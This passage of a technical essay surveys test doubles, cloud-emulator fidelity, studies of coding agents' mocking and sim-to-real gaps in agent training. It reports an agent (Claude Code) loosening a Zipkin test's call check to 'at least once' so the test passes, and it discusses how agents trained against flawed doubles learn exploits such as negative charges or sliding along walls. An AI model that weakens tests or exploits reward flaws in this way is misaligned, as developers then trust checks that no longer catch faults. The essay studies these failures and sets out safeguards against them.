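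Recorded responses have the right field names, formats and error messages even if nobody on the team knows them. But a recording can't show whether the request was sensible. If the shop sends 20 for a $20 order to a service that expects cents, the recording tool saves the request and a successful reply, and the test passes on every replay.

A recording that a team makes once and keeps will also go out of date, like any other stub. If the payment company starts returning a new error next month, the replayed test will still receive the old success response. Google limits the problem by recording continuously.

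A recording also has no reply for a call that nobody made during recording. If a programmer adds refunds to the shop, the test can't pass until someone records again. Requests often contain parts that change every time, such as the date, so the replay tool also needs rules about which differences to ignore. A rule that ignores too much can do more harm than a missing reply, because it can let a test pass despite a bug. Suppose the shop sends a random idempotency key with each charge and the tool ignores keys. A faulty retry with a new key then gets the same recorded reply as a correct retry that reuses the original key.

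Faithful replay is hard even within a single program. RICK, the tool that Tiwari and colleagues built to turn recordings into mocks, finds methods that call other objects and records those calls. It also saves the state of the object that owns each method, so that a test can rebuild that state before rerunning the method.

RICK produced tests for only 128 of the 212 suitable methods that ran in the researchers' three programs. In some cases the method never reached the call RICK would have mocked. In others the saved state was too big, and RICK failed on one 454 MB object even with 9 GB of memory.

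Nearly half of RICK's 294 tests failed to reproduce the recorded behaviour. Of these, 57 ran but failed at least one check, and 83 crashed, 74 of them because the code hit an empty value. In one failing test, a mock replaced a list of points that the method was meant to loop over. The loop didn't run, so the method took a path it had not taken in the recording.

The team then planted 449 faults in methods that had at least one working test, counting only faults in lines that the tests reached. The tests caught 210 of them, or 47%. Some of the others may have been harmless changes that no test could detect.

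Although the paper's title includes the word "production", Tiwari and colleagues designed the workloads themselves. For the route planner, they looked up journeys from their homes to their office in Stockholm. The chosen methods ran more than 7.5 million times, but the experiment recorded only the first call to each. The researchers acknowledge that RICK is weak on rare cases. A service that fails once in 10,000 calls would probably show no failures in a recording like this.

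### Running the real dependency locally

A team that can install the dependency can test against it directly instead of imitating it. For example, its tests can start a real database in a *container*, which packages a program with the files it needs, and delete the container afterwards. Testers call such a setup *hermetic* if it is isolated from everything outside the test.

Because a local copy runs the service's real code, it catches wrong assumptions about names, formats and stored data, along with most errors that bad input can cause. It also catches drift if the team updates the copy whenever production changes. The problems it misses come mostly from differences between the test and production environments. A test database may have different settings from production, far less data and only one user. Google reports that configuration changes are the main cause of its major outages, including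 a global one in 2013 that followed an untested change to its network settings.

Testing against real copies of a service takes setup and waiting time. *Enhanced Playback of Automated Service Emulation Models Using Entropy Analysis* (2016) describes the older practice of installing services on virtual machines, where testers struggled with complicated configuration and had to maintain a copy of every service. Containers have eased both problems, but Google still finds it practically impossible to run separate copies of all its connected services, so some of its tests combine local programs with shared ones.

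### How far emulators differ from the cloud

Nobody outside the payment company can install its software, and outsiders can't install most of the services that Amazon and Microsoft rent out over the internet either. Developers who use these cloud services often test with an *emulator*, a fake of a whole service that runs on their own computer. In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, Mazhar, Alam and colleagues measured how well two popular emulators match the originals. Microsoft's Azurite imitates the company's Azure storage services. LocalStack, made by another company, imitates services from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

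The researchers used *differential testing*. A program generated sequences of calls, sent them to both the emulator and the real service, and compared the replies and some of the stored data. Unlike a contract test, this can find differences that no programmer thought to look for.

Of 255 operations, 94 (37%) behaved differently in an emulator than in the real service in at least one case. Many of these differences made the emulator permissive. About 8% of the differences occurred because an emulator accepted a request without the authorisation that the real service requires. Seven differences didn't appear in the replies. For example, when asked to restore a deleted storage container (a kind of folder), the emulator Azurite gave the same reply as Azure but created a new, empty container.

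Testing by the emulators' developers had not prevented this. They had certified 37 of the 94 operations as fully supported, and 22 of those had passed all five types of LocalStack check.

The advice that a service's owner should maintain the fake also has limits. Microsoft's own emulator differed from the real service on 34 of 105 operations (32%), and LocalStack on 60 of 150 (40%). The two imitate different services, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but owning the service clearly wasn't enough to keep Microsoft's emulator faithful. A major cloud provider told the researchers that the engineers who write an emulator are often not the ones who built the service.

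Mazhar and colleagues then ran the tests of ten open-source projects on both the emulators and the real services. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for ordinary mocks. Of the 893 tests that called the cloud, 96 (about 11%) passed with the emulator and failed with the real service, while four did the opposite.

That average depends heavily on one project, DurableTask, which accounts for 79 of the 96 false passes. Without it, the rate is 17 out of 792, or about 2%, and five of the ten projects had no mismatched results. One of DurableTask's tests deletes a storage container and then creates another with the same name. Azurite deletes the old container immediately. Azure accepts the request but finishes the deletion later, and rejects the new container until then. A program that never reuses a name so quickly would not have this problem in production, so some of the 96 false passes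 may not reflect faults users would notice.

The researchers also built a tool that decides where each test should run. It starts every test on the emulator, then repeats it on the real cloud if the test uses an operation known to differ, unless the same sequence of calls has already given matching results. Compared with running everything on the cloud, this saved all the cloud requests for one project, none for DurableTask, and 30%, 47% and 99% for three others. The evaluation assumed an up-to-date list of differences and kept the cloud version fixed, so it doesn't show how the savings would change as the cloud service changes.

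Saving money may not be the best reason to use an emulator. One of the projects, Orleans, made about 120,000 cloud requests each time its tests ran, and 500 runs cost $74.50, or about 15 cents each.

### Reference models and cloned services

Emulator developers usually react after the service changes. Mazhar and colleagues suggest that the provider instead start with an *executable reference model*, a simple program that defines the correct behaviour, and test the real service against it. Customers could then use the model as their emulator. Amazon has already checked ShardStore, a storage component of its S3 service, against such models, but turning them into emulators for customers is still a proposal.

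If the provider repeated the comparison after every change, drift would show up first in its own tests. But the model is a second description of the service that someone has to keep correct, and only the provider is well placed to do that. A model that left out slow deletion would mislead DurableTask's developers just as Azurite does.

Others want AI to write the doubles. Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* that people can't keep up with the real services by hand. Moto, the library behind LocalStack, covered 236 of the 731 operations (32%) in four AWS services they examined. In places it also allowed operations that AWS refuses, such as deleting a virtual network that still had an internet gateway attached.

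In their design, a language model reads the provider's documentation and describes each resource as a *state machine*, a list of the states it can be in and the operations that move it between them. Each operation has conditions. For example, a program may not delete a public internet address while a network device is using it. Test sequences then run on both the emulator and the real cloud, and any differences go back to the language model for correction.

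Mazhar and colleagues found that Microsoft's machine-readable description of one storage service gave limits for only 63 of 107 parameters, and that rules such as the need for authorisation often appeared only in the accompanying text. A program that reads the text could pick up those rules. If a behaviour isn't described in the text, the emulator's accuracy depends on the second step.

At least one company, StrongDM, says it already builds doubles on this scale. *Digital Twin Universe*, an undated page on the software company's website, describes clones of Okta (a login service), Jira, Slack and three Google office products. The company runs thousands of test scenarios an hour on them, without the live services' fees or request limits. Simon Willison, a programmer who saw a demonstration, wrote in February 2026 that the clones were the part that impressed him most. StrongDM was using them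 to test software that manages people's permissions across connected services.

StrongDM builds each clone from the service's published interface and from unusual cases it has observed, then compares it with the live service until it stops finding differences. It publishes no figures on how closely the clones match, and "no more differences" can mean little or a lot depending on the search. Suppose a tester makes $n$ random comparisons and finds none. If a share $p$ of such calls really differed, the chance of that result would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

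$$
p \approx \frac{3}{n}
$$

If a double matches the real service in all of 300 comparisons, the two could still differ on up to about 1% of calls, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a test run with thousands of scenarios an hour would make such calls constantly. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of call that the tester sampled. If every comparison used a valid login, the results don't show whether the double handles expired logins correctly.

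### Which method catches which mistake

The table applies these methods to the kinds of wrong belief that can make a double unfaithful. The entries are inferred from how each method works, because nobody has tested all the methods side by side.

| Method | Names and formats | Units | State | Errors | Order and timing | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract tests | Yes | If the real service supplies the unit | Cases somebody wrote | Those the test server can produce | Seldom | At the next run |
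| Consumer-driven contracts | Yes | Seldom | Cases the provider sets up | Those in the contract | Seldom | Before the provider releases a change |
| Record and replay | For recorded calls | No | In the recorded order only | Those that occurred during recording | Seldom | When somebody records again |
| Real dependency run locally | Yes | If the test checks the effect | Yes | Most, except outages | Partly | If the version matches production |
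| Differential testing | Yes | If it compares effects | If it compares stored data | Those that bad input causes | Some | At the next run |
| Provider's reference model | Yes | If the test checks the effect | Yes | Those in the model | Those in the model | When the provider tests a change |

Undocumented behaviour is hard for all of these methods to catch because nobody knows to check for it. Engineers at Google refer to *Hyrum's Law*, which holds that users come to depend on everything they can observe about a service, documented or not. The shop might unintentionally rely on the payment company listing charges from newest to oldest. Its contract tests wouldn't check the order, and the company could change it without breaking any promise. Differential testing might find the difference, but only if it compared the order.

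Rare failures are hard to reproduce in a double because the real service seldom produces them during a test. Mazhar and colleagues left network timeouts out of their study. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026), which evaluates banking software using the AWS emulator Moto, notes that Moto doesn't imitate AWS's delays or its *throttling* (slowing or refusing requests that arrive too fast). A program could pass every test on such an emulator and still fail under heavy traffic.

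Engineers can cause some failures on purpose. Google runs thousands of tests a week that introduce faults into its own systems, and it accepts that any problem the tests expose in production already affects users. The shop can't switch off part of the payment company, but it can put a small program between its checkout and the company's test server to discard a reply. It can then make the fake handle the retry as the real service does.

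## Do AI coding agents write over-mocked tests?

Programmers now have *coding agents* write many of their tests. In these programs, a language model reads and edits a project's files and runs commands, including tests. An agent that writes a test also decides which dependencies to replace with test doubles. Agents add mocks somewhat more often than people do, but nobody has established how many of those mocks are unnecessary.

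### Counting mocks in 1.2 million commits

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) compares commits (saved sets of changes) by coding agents with those by other authors in public code on GitHub. The sample has about 1.2 million commits from 2025, in 2,168 projects written mainly in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Every project contained files for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or Cursor, so its developers had at least set up an agent.

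Many agents are named as author or co-author of their commits. Hora and Robbes searched for these names and found 48,563 agent commits. They checked 500 by hand, and all were correctly identified. But developers can also commit an agent's code under only their own names, so some of the other commits probably contain agents' work. This would make agent and non-agent commits look more alike than they are.

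The researchers identified mocks by searching test files for new names containing "mock", "stub", "spy", "fake" or "dummy", and for Python's patching functions. In this study, "mock" therefore means any test double, including hand-written ones, which most counts of mocking by human programmers leave out. A hand check of 100 of these commits confirmed 94.

| | Agents | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
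| Commits that changed tests | 23% | 13% |
| Test-changing commits that added a mock | 36% | 26% |
| All commits that added a mock to a test | 8% | 3% |

The last row is calculated from the paper's counts. Agents added mocks in 36% of their test commits, but the paper's abstract omits the word "test" and gives 36% as the share of all agent commits, which is more than four times the true figure. The rate for test commits was similar for Cursor (37%), Copilot (36%) and Claude (34%).

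Hora and Robbes also conclude that agents use a narrower range of doubles. They looked at the 496 projects in which an agent had added at least one mock:

| Word in the double's name | Projects where agents used it | Projects where others used it |
|---|---|---|
| Mock | 95% | 91% |
| Spy | 33% | 51% |
| Fake | 32% | 57% |
| Dummy | 19% | 40% |

These percentages are shares of projects, so a project with a single fake counts as much as one with a hundred. Across the whole study, other authors made about ten times as many mock-adding commits as agents did, so they had many more chances to use a less common kind of double at least once. A double's name also doesn't reliably show its kind, since programmers can use Python's `Mock` as a stub.

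### Does the gap show over-mocking?

The study recorded whether a commit added a mock, but not whether the test needed one. It counts an agent that mocks calls to the payment company the same as one that mocks the shop's own `Order` class, though only the second is likely to be over-mocking.

Part of the gap also comes from differences between projects. Among projects created in 2025, 34% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 29% of other authors', so the gap is about half as wide. Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other authors inside the same project. In 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median rates were 36% for agents and 28% for others, which the researchers class as a small effect. In 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, a negligible effect. Agents in that second group had typically made only five test commits per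 project, too few for a reliable rate.

Developers may also give agents different work from what they do themselves. If they mostly ask agents to write unit tests for code that has none, a high rate of mocking would be normal. Two of the agent commits that Hora and Robbes describe add such tests, described as "comprehensive" in the commit messages.

Commit size could matter as much. The study counts a commit once if it adds any mocks, so larger commits are more likely to count. If every new test had a 10% chance of introducing a mock, whoever wrote it, a commit with three new tests would have a 27% chance of adding at least one mock, and a commit with four would have a 34% chance. One extra test per commit would then produce most of the gap between 26% and 36%. The study doesn't report the number of mocks per test, which would settle the question.

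Hora and Robbes describe an earlier experiment in which researchers asked the language model GPT-4o to decide what to mock in Apache Dubbo, a Java system, and compared its answers with the developers' choices. The model tended to mock more. Differences in projects or tasks can't explain this result, but the experiment covered only one older model and one system, and the developers' choices weren't necessarily right.

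### MockBench

Ning and colleagues, whose payment example appeared earlier, studied the quality of the test doubles that models and agents write. Their benchmark, MockBench, has 165 tasks from open-source projects, 59 in Java and 106 in Python. Each task starts from a working set of tests, the *reference*. The researchers removed the lines that create mocks, stub their answers and check calls, and a model or agent had to write replacements.

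Six language models each answered in a single response, without running anything. Three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) could run the tests, read the errors and revise their work for up to five minutes. All three agents used DeepSeek-v4-pro, one of the six models, so the fairest comparison is between the agents and DeepSeek-v4-pro without an agent. Comparing the agents with the average of all six models would mix the effect of running the tests with differences between the models.

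| | DeepSeek alone | The three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Java tests that passed | 44% | 71–89% |
| Python tests that passed | 87% | 79–96% |
| Reference's checks on calls that were reproduced, Java | 61% | 46–60% |
| Reference's checks on calls that were reproduced, Python | 72% | 37–47% |
| Planted faults caught, Java | 69% | 60–71% |
| Planted faults caught, Python | 98% | 70–90% |

The planted faults changed how the code calls its dependencies, such as by repeating a call, dropping one or swapping the order of two. The researchers kept only faults that the reference's checks on calls caught, so the reference would score 100%.

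Running the tests helped the agents produce Java tests that passed, because they could use compiler errors to fix wrong types and missing imports. It didn't help them reproduce the checks. This is clearest in the Python results. The Java comparison is less fair to the agents because only passing tests were scored for checks and faults. The agents got many more Java tests to pass, and the additional ones may have been harder.

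The agents' stubs were no better in Python. DeepSeek alone scored 64% and the agents averaged 49% on a measure that combines the share of the reference's return values and errors that a test reproduces with the share of the test's own that match the reference. When the researchers raised the time limit from five minutes to ten, more tests passed, but their test doubles matched the reference no better.

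The agents ran on DeepSeek, so these results may not apply to agents that use other models. GPT-5.5, in a single response, passed as many Java tests as the weakest agent and caught 91% of the planted Java faults, more than any of the three agents. The study didn't run the agents on GPT-5.5, so it doesn't show whether a stronger model would also lose accuracy when it revised its tests.

### How the doubles went wrong

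Ning and colleagues sorted the mistakes of DeepSeek and the three agents into ten types:

| Part of the test | Types of mistake |
|---|---|
| Mock objects | No mock for a dependency; a real object instead of a mock |
| Stubs | No answer for a call; one answer for all arguments where the reference had several; a wrong answer |
| Checks on calls | No check; loose check of the arguments; no check of the number of calls; no check of their order; no check that the program waited for a call to finish |

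The reference version of one stub for Apollo, a configuration management system, returned "true" for one combination of arguments and "false" for all others. The agent's version returned "true" for any arguments.

DeepSeek on its own most often made mistakes in stubs, which were wrong in 71% of its faulty Java tests and 69% of its faulty Python tests. The agents most often made mistakes in the checks on calls, which were wrong in 67% of their faulty Java tests and 82% of their faulty Python tests. DeepSeek's percentages are rough. They all match whole sevenths for Java and whole sixteenths for Python, so they may come from as few as seven faulty Java tests and sixteen faulty Python tests.

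A test for Zipkin, a tool that traces requests through a system, shows how an agent can weaken a check. The reference test required exactly two calls to a method that looks up a database's version. Claude Code first wrote a check for one call, and the test failed. It then changed the check to "at least once", which passed but would also accept more than two calls.

Whether that matters depends on the method. Looking up a version number changes nothing, and Trenk and Bly would mostly not check such calls. The same edit to a test of the shop would be serious, because a test that only requires `charge` to be called "at least once" would pass even if the code charged the customer twice.

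This uncertainty affects all of MockBench's fidelity scores, which measure agreement with the reference tests. Nobody compared the doubles with the real dependencies, so a stub that copied a mistake in the reference tests would score well, and a more accurate stub could lose points.

MockBench also can't detect over-mocking, because it counts using the real object as a mistake. In another Apollo test, the model created a real configuration object and filled it with data, where the reference used a mock. The researchers built the references by mocking objects from external libraries or from outside the class under test, and they added mocks to the Java tests that lacked them. An agent that followed Google's advice to prefer real implementations would do badly on MockBench.

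Finally, Ning and colleagues removed the dependencies' source code and cut off the network, so that the agents had to imitate code they could not inspect. The shop is in a similar position with its payment company. But an agent working on an ordinary project can usually read the classes its team wrote, and might write better doubles after doing so.

### Why rewarding passing tests might encourage mocks

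Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add tests for `checkout` and make sure they pass. The agent works on a computer without network access, and its first test uses the real `PaymentsClient`, so the test fails with a connection error. Setting up a local server would take many steps, each of which could fail. The agent can get a pass much sooner with one line:

```python
payments = Mock()
```

The mock also removes every later failure that the payment company could cause.

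Training could strengthen the habit of over-mocking. If a test passes on 70% of attempts with the real dependency and 95% with a mock, rewarding the agent for passing tests would make it more likely to choose the mock, even though the test with the real dependency is more informative.

Neither study tested this hypothesis. The closest evidence is the Zipkin repair, in which an agent weakened a test after a failure. But the task had already required a mock, so the repair doesn't show whether the agent would have chosen one. GPT-4o's choices in Dubbo suggest another cause. The model was deciding what to mock rather than trying to get a failing test to pass, so it may have learned its mocking habits from mock-heavy tests that people wrote.

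A smaller experiment by Ning and colleagues suggests one safeguard, which is to stop agents from editing a test's checks so that they can't loosen them to get a pass. The researchers left the reference tests' mocks and checks in place and asked only for the missing Java stubs. All the agents' tests passed, and their stubbed answers matched the reference slightly better than DeepSeek's did.

Researchers could directly test whether rewarding passing tests causes over-mocking by training the same agent twice on the same tasks. One version would be rewarded for tests that pass, and the other for tests that normally pass but fail when the real dependency has a planted fault. If the first version mocked more, the reward would be the likely cause.

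### Do written instructions help?

Developers can give a coding agent standing instructions in a file, usually called `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, that it reads when it starts work. Hora and Robbes recommend including rules about mocks. They searched GitHub in October 2025 and found that, of about 112,000 `CLAUDE.md` files, 102,000 mentioned tests but only 13,000 mentioned mocks.

Two projects in their study gave agents opposite instructions. Browser-use, a tool that lets AI models operate a web browser, has the rule "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!", with an exception only for the language model. The researchers found five agent commits there that added mocks, two of which seem to break the rule. Home Assistant, which controls household devices, tells agents to mock external APIs, and 61 of the 87 test commits by its agents added mocks. Both results suggest that agents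 respond to such rules. But Home Assistant works with many outside devices and services, so its agents might have mocked just as much without the instruction.

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of mocking instructions. The nearest evidence is about instruction files in general. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 programming tasks from 12 projects, with and without the instruction files that the projects' developers had written. The agents generally followed the instructions. Their success rate was 2.4 percentage points higher with the files, a difference that could easily be chance. Instruction files in general raised costs by over 20% on average.

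That is mildly encouraging for a rule about mocks, since an agent that follows other rules may follow this one. The study's success rate is less relevant because it measured how often the agent's code passed the researchers' tests, so it would not show whether a file improved the agent's own tests.

Other researchers have examined how developers should write and supply these files. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested four features of a file's structure and noted that no earlier controlled comparison had validated the usual advice, such as keeping the file under about 300 lines. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared ways of giving the file's contents to the agent.

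Until somebody tests such rules, a team has to rely on the reasons for them. The shop's file might include these:

```text
- Use the real Order class in tests.
- For payments, use FakePayments. Do not write a new double.
- If you must mock a class, use create_autospec, not Mock().
- Do not loosen or delete an assertion to make a test pass.
  Report the failure instead.
```

The first three rules specify which double the agent should use, so they are more practical than a general warning against over-mocking. The fourth addresses repairs like the one in Zipkin.

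The shop can enforce some of these rules without relying on the agent to follow them. A short program could reject any test that contains a bare `Mock()`, much as OpenStack's developers searched their tests for a misused assertion. It could also flag every commit that changes an existing assertion for a person to review. The shop would still need its contract tests, since neither check would detect a `FakePayments` that counts in dollars.

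## What changes when an agent is trained against a double?

A double in a test affects whether anyone notices a bug, but it doesn't change the code. The shop's checkout was already right or wrong before the test ran. When developers train an AI agent on a double, the double's answers also shape what the agent does afterwards.

Developers often train agents by *reinforcement learning*. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) describes an agent that interacts with an unknown environment and tries to choose the actions that bring the largest total payoff, or *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its learned rule for choosing the next action. The policy is partly random at first, so the agent handles the same task differently each time. A program scores every attempt, and the training algorithm makes actions from high-scoring attempts more likely and actions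 from low-scoring attempts less likely. After enough attempts, the agent earns more reward in the environment where it practised.

Suppose the shop wants to train an agent to handle its customers' payments. It can't let an untrained agent make a million charges through the payment company, so it gives the agent a *simulated tool* such as `FakePayments`. Training then reinforces whatever earns reward with `FakePayments`. The real company's behaviour affects what the agent learns only to the extent that the fake's author copied it.

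### No signal, signal against and exploitation

A gap in the double can leave the agent with no signal about something that matters. Stripe's idempotency keys stop a repeated request from charging the customer twice. If the simulated tool accepts keys but ignores them, and never charges twice, attempts with and without a key earn the same reward. An agent that doesn't already send keys has no reason to start. An agent that does may continue, but the training does nothing to preserve the habit. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that mismatches between a simulator and the world can lead to serious errors.

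Training against a double can also discourage a good habit. A careful agent checks that a payment went through before it tells the customer. Each check takes time and often money, so developers may subtract a little reward for every extra step. If payments never fail in the double, checking only lowers the agent's reward, and training gradually removes the habit.

*Exploitation* happens when the double rewards an action that the real service would reject. Suppose the agent's task is to refund $5, and the reward depends on the customer's balance in `FakePayments`. The agent can earn the full reward by charging −500 cents, which the fake wrongly accepts. If the agent tries this call once by chance, the reward makes it more likely to repeat the call, whether or not it understands that it has found a bug. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) warn in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to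 Reality for Reinforcement Learning* that a robot trained on a flawed physics model can learn behaviour that damages it in the real world.

One flaw can have more than one of these effects. If creating each idempotency key takes the agent an extra step, a double that ignores keys discourages the agent from creating them, rather than giving no signal either way.

### A call that fails silently

An invented example shows how a double can reverse the ranking of two policies. An agent has to save a customer's new address through an outside service. The service always replies "OK", but each attempt has an independent 10% chance of not saving the address. The double always saves it. The agent's reward is 1 if the address is saved at the end and 0 if not, minus 0.02 for each check or retry. Checks are always accurate.

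One policy makes the call and stops. The other checks the result and, if the call failed, retries once and checks again. With the real service, the careful policy fails only if both calls fail, so it succeeds 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the time. It always pays for one check, and in 10% of cases it also pays for a retry and another check:

$$
0.99 - 0.02 \times (1 + 0.1 \times 2) = 0.966
$$

| Policy | Score with the double | Score with the real service |
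|---|---|---|
| Act without checking | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Check, then retry and recheck once if needed | 0.98 | 0.966 |

Training on the double favours the policy that doesn't check, which leaves ten customers in a hundred with the wrong address instead of one. (The final check doesn't improve that figure, because the agent doesn't try a third time, but it lets the agent report the failure.)

In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a policy's *sim-to-real gap* as its score in simulation minus its score in reality. The gap here is 0.10 without checking and 0.014 with it. The double inflates the score more without checking because a policy that doesn't check depends entirely on calls succeeding. Liu and colleagues think this kind of mismatch is often the most severe for agents that use tools, because simulated calls return clean results while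 real ones can time out or partly fail.

Checking is worthwhile with the real service only if it is cheap enough. If each check or retry costs $c$, the two policies score the same when

$$
0.99 - 1.2c = 0.90, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = 0.075
$$

Above 0.075, the agent would do better not to check, and the double would have taught the right habit by luck. For any failure rate $p$, the break-even cost is

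$$
c = \frac{p(1-p)}{1+2p}
$$

If a double never fails, $p$ and the break-even point are both zero, so even the smallest check lowers the score.

The formula also shows how accurate the double needs to be. With a penalty of 0.02 for checking, checking is worthwhile once calls fail more than about 2.1% of the time. A double that failed on 3% of calls would understate the real rate by more than two thirds, but the careful policy would still score higher against it, 0.978 to 0.970.

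A double that fails too often does less harm in this example than one that never fails. If the double failed on 10% of calls and the real service never did, the agent would lose 0.02 per task to unnecessary checks. An agent trained on the double that never fails loses 0.066 per task with the real service.

### How close does the double have to be?

Kearns and Singh proved that if a model of an environment gives nearly the right reward in every situation, and nearly the right chance of each outcome for every action, then any policy will earn nearly the same total reward in the model as in the real environment. This result is known as the *simulation lemma*. Longer tasks require a more accurate model. In Kearns and Singh's version, doubling the number of steps cuts the permitted error to a quarter or less.

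Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, worked out the largest difference in total reward that a given error can cause. Their reasoning applies, for example, to a service that times out on 1% of calls and a double that never does. The two behave alike on any one call with a probability of 99%, and on 50 calls in a row with a probability of 0.99^50, or about 60%. If the agent is rewarded only at the end, based on whether it succeeded, its success rate could therefore be up to 40 percentage points lower with the real service, although an agent that handles timeouts well would lose much less. Over five calls, the largest possible drop is about 5 points.

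Training adds another source of loss because it may select the wrong policy. Lobel and Parr show that the loss is at most the double's error for the policy that is best in reality plus its error for the policy that is best in the double. In the address example, this bound is 0.014 + 0.10 = 0.114, and the actual loss is 0.066.

The lemma requires accuracy in every situation, whereas an ordinary test needs it only for the calls the code makes. An agent's calls change as it learns, so a double that was accurate enough at the start of training may not be later. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that accounts for this by weighting the double's errors according to how often the policy encounters them.

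If an untrained agent handles 1,000 refunds and tries a negative charge in only one, a double that gets only negative charges wrong would score 99.9% accuracy in a check of the agent's calls. But if the negative charge earns more reward than the agent's other attempts, training makes it more common. The agent may eventually use it for every refund, and the same double would then be wrong every time.

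Recorded traffic has the same weakness, because training can lead the agent to make calls that nobody recorded. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the lemma for models learned from data. The error bound in this version has one term for the model's inaccuracy and another for the difference between the new policy and the one that gathered the data.

Even when a double's errors favour no particular policy, they make the winning policy look too good. Suppose ten policies would all score 0.90 with the real service, and the double scores each of them 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low with equal probability. The double will almost certainly overrate at least one, so the developers will pick a policy that scores 0.95 in training but 0.90 with the real service. Muratore and colleagues call this overestimate the *simulation optimization bias*. Scores from the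 training environment are therefore poor evidence of how an agent will do with the real service.

### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues studied exploitation by running the same agents in a simulator and on a real robot. They trained nine agents in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, for 500 million steps each. The agents had to find their way to a given point in rooms they had never seen.

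When an agent in Habitat walked into a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. Many simulators and video games work this way because it makes movement smooth for human players. The agents learned to use the slide as a shortcut. Habitat measured each slide as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through the wall, so a route's measured length could be less than that of the shortest possible route. The real robot has bump sensors and stops when it touches something.

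The researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts in a 6.5 by 10 metre room and made a 3D scan of each layout. The agents attempted the same routes in the scans and in the room. The robot's 405 runs took about 40 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

With sliding on, all but one of the agents succeeded on nearly every simulated run, but their success in the real room varied widely. The researchers then searched for the simulator settings that best predicted the real results. The best settings changed only one thing from the original, which was that a collision stopped the agent instead of letting it slide.

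| Correlation between simulated and real scores | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Efficiency (success, adjusted for the length of the route) | 0.603 | 0.875 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 would mean no linear relation. The new figures probably overstate the agreement somewhat, because the researchers chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine agents. Five of the 36 pairs of agents still ranked differently in simulation and reality, down from nine.

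The improvement concerns *evaluation*. Kadian and colleagues didn't retrain the agents between the two measurements, so the correlations don't show that training without sliding produces a better robot. For that, the nine agents have to be split by how they were trained. These averages, calculated from the paper's figures, are for efficiency:

| | Simulated homes, sliding on | Simulated homes, sliding off | Real room |
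|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents trained with sliding | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Six agents trained without sliding | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

In the simulated homes, the agents trained with sliding lost 44% of their score when the researchers switched sliding off, while the others lost 27%. This is good evidence that training on the flawed simulator made the agents depend on the flaw.

The results from the real room are less clear. Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but the agents trained with sliding did slightly better there on average than the others. The comparison isn't a fair test of sliding, because only the six others trained with random errors in their movements. The room was also a single space with a few boxes, so the agents may have had less opportunity to slide than in a furnished home.

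*Out of the Box* (2021), by another team, reports that the exploit caused trouble on a real robot, where agents trained in Habitat tended to get stuck when they tried to slide along real walls.

Kadian and colleagues argue that a simulator needn't be a perfect copy, as long as the agents that do better in it also do better in reality. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* later supported this, reporting a strong correlation between simulated and real performance over more than 1,500 paired runs with robot arms, in simulators that were not full replicas. But such simulators seem to be the exception, since *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation* (2025) still gives poor correlation as the main reason few researchers evaluate robots in simulation.

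### Varying the simulator

The researchers could turn off sliding because they had noticed it. For errors that nobody has noticed, roboticists usually use *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator during training so that the agent can't rely on any one version of it. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used it in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* to train a vision system to locate objects, using only simulated images with random, unrealistic surface patterns. The system then located real objects to within 1.5 cm. They reasoned that if the simulated scenes vary enough, the real world may look like one more variation.

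Developers can also vary a simulator's physics. Muratore and colleagues changed values such as mass and friction while training policies for two balancing tasks, one of which was to keep a ball on a tilting plate. The policies then worked on the real devices without further training.

For the address service, developers could pick a new failure rate between 0 and 20% for each attempt. Averaged over that range, the careful policy scores 0.963 and the careless one 0.90, so training would favour checking. The developers wouldn't need to know that the true rate was 10%. But if they assumed the service was reliable and varied the rate only between 0 and 2%, the careless policy would score higher, at 0.99 against 0.979.

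The range of variations therefore has to be realistic, even if the individual versions aren't. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that engineers usually start by building a simulator and adjusting it to match the real system closely, so that random variations around it will cover reality. It also notes that developers may give the policy a memory. An agent with a memory could learn to check more often after it discovers a failed call.

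Randomising a double doesn't correct a mistake that every version shares, and developers can only vary the features they think of. If a developer varies the failure rate, the delays and the wording of the error messages, but every version ignores idempotency keys, the agent gets no feedback on how it uses them.

### A hidden fault and a learned habit

A double used for training can create a fault, whereas an ordinary double hides one that is already in the code. The distinction is real but not sharp, because programmers also change their code until its tests pass. Ruka's programs that still handle a reply the real dependency no longer gives are a mild example of a double shaping code.

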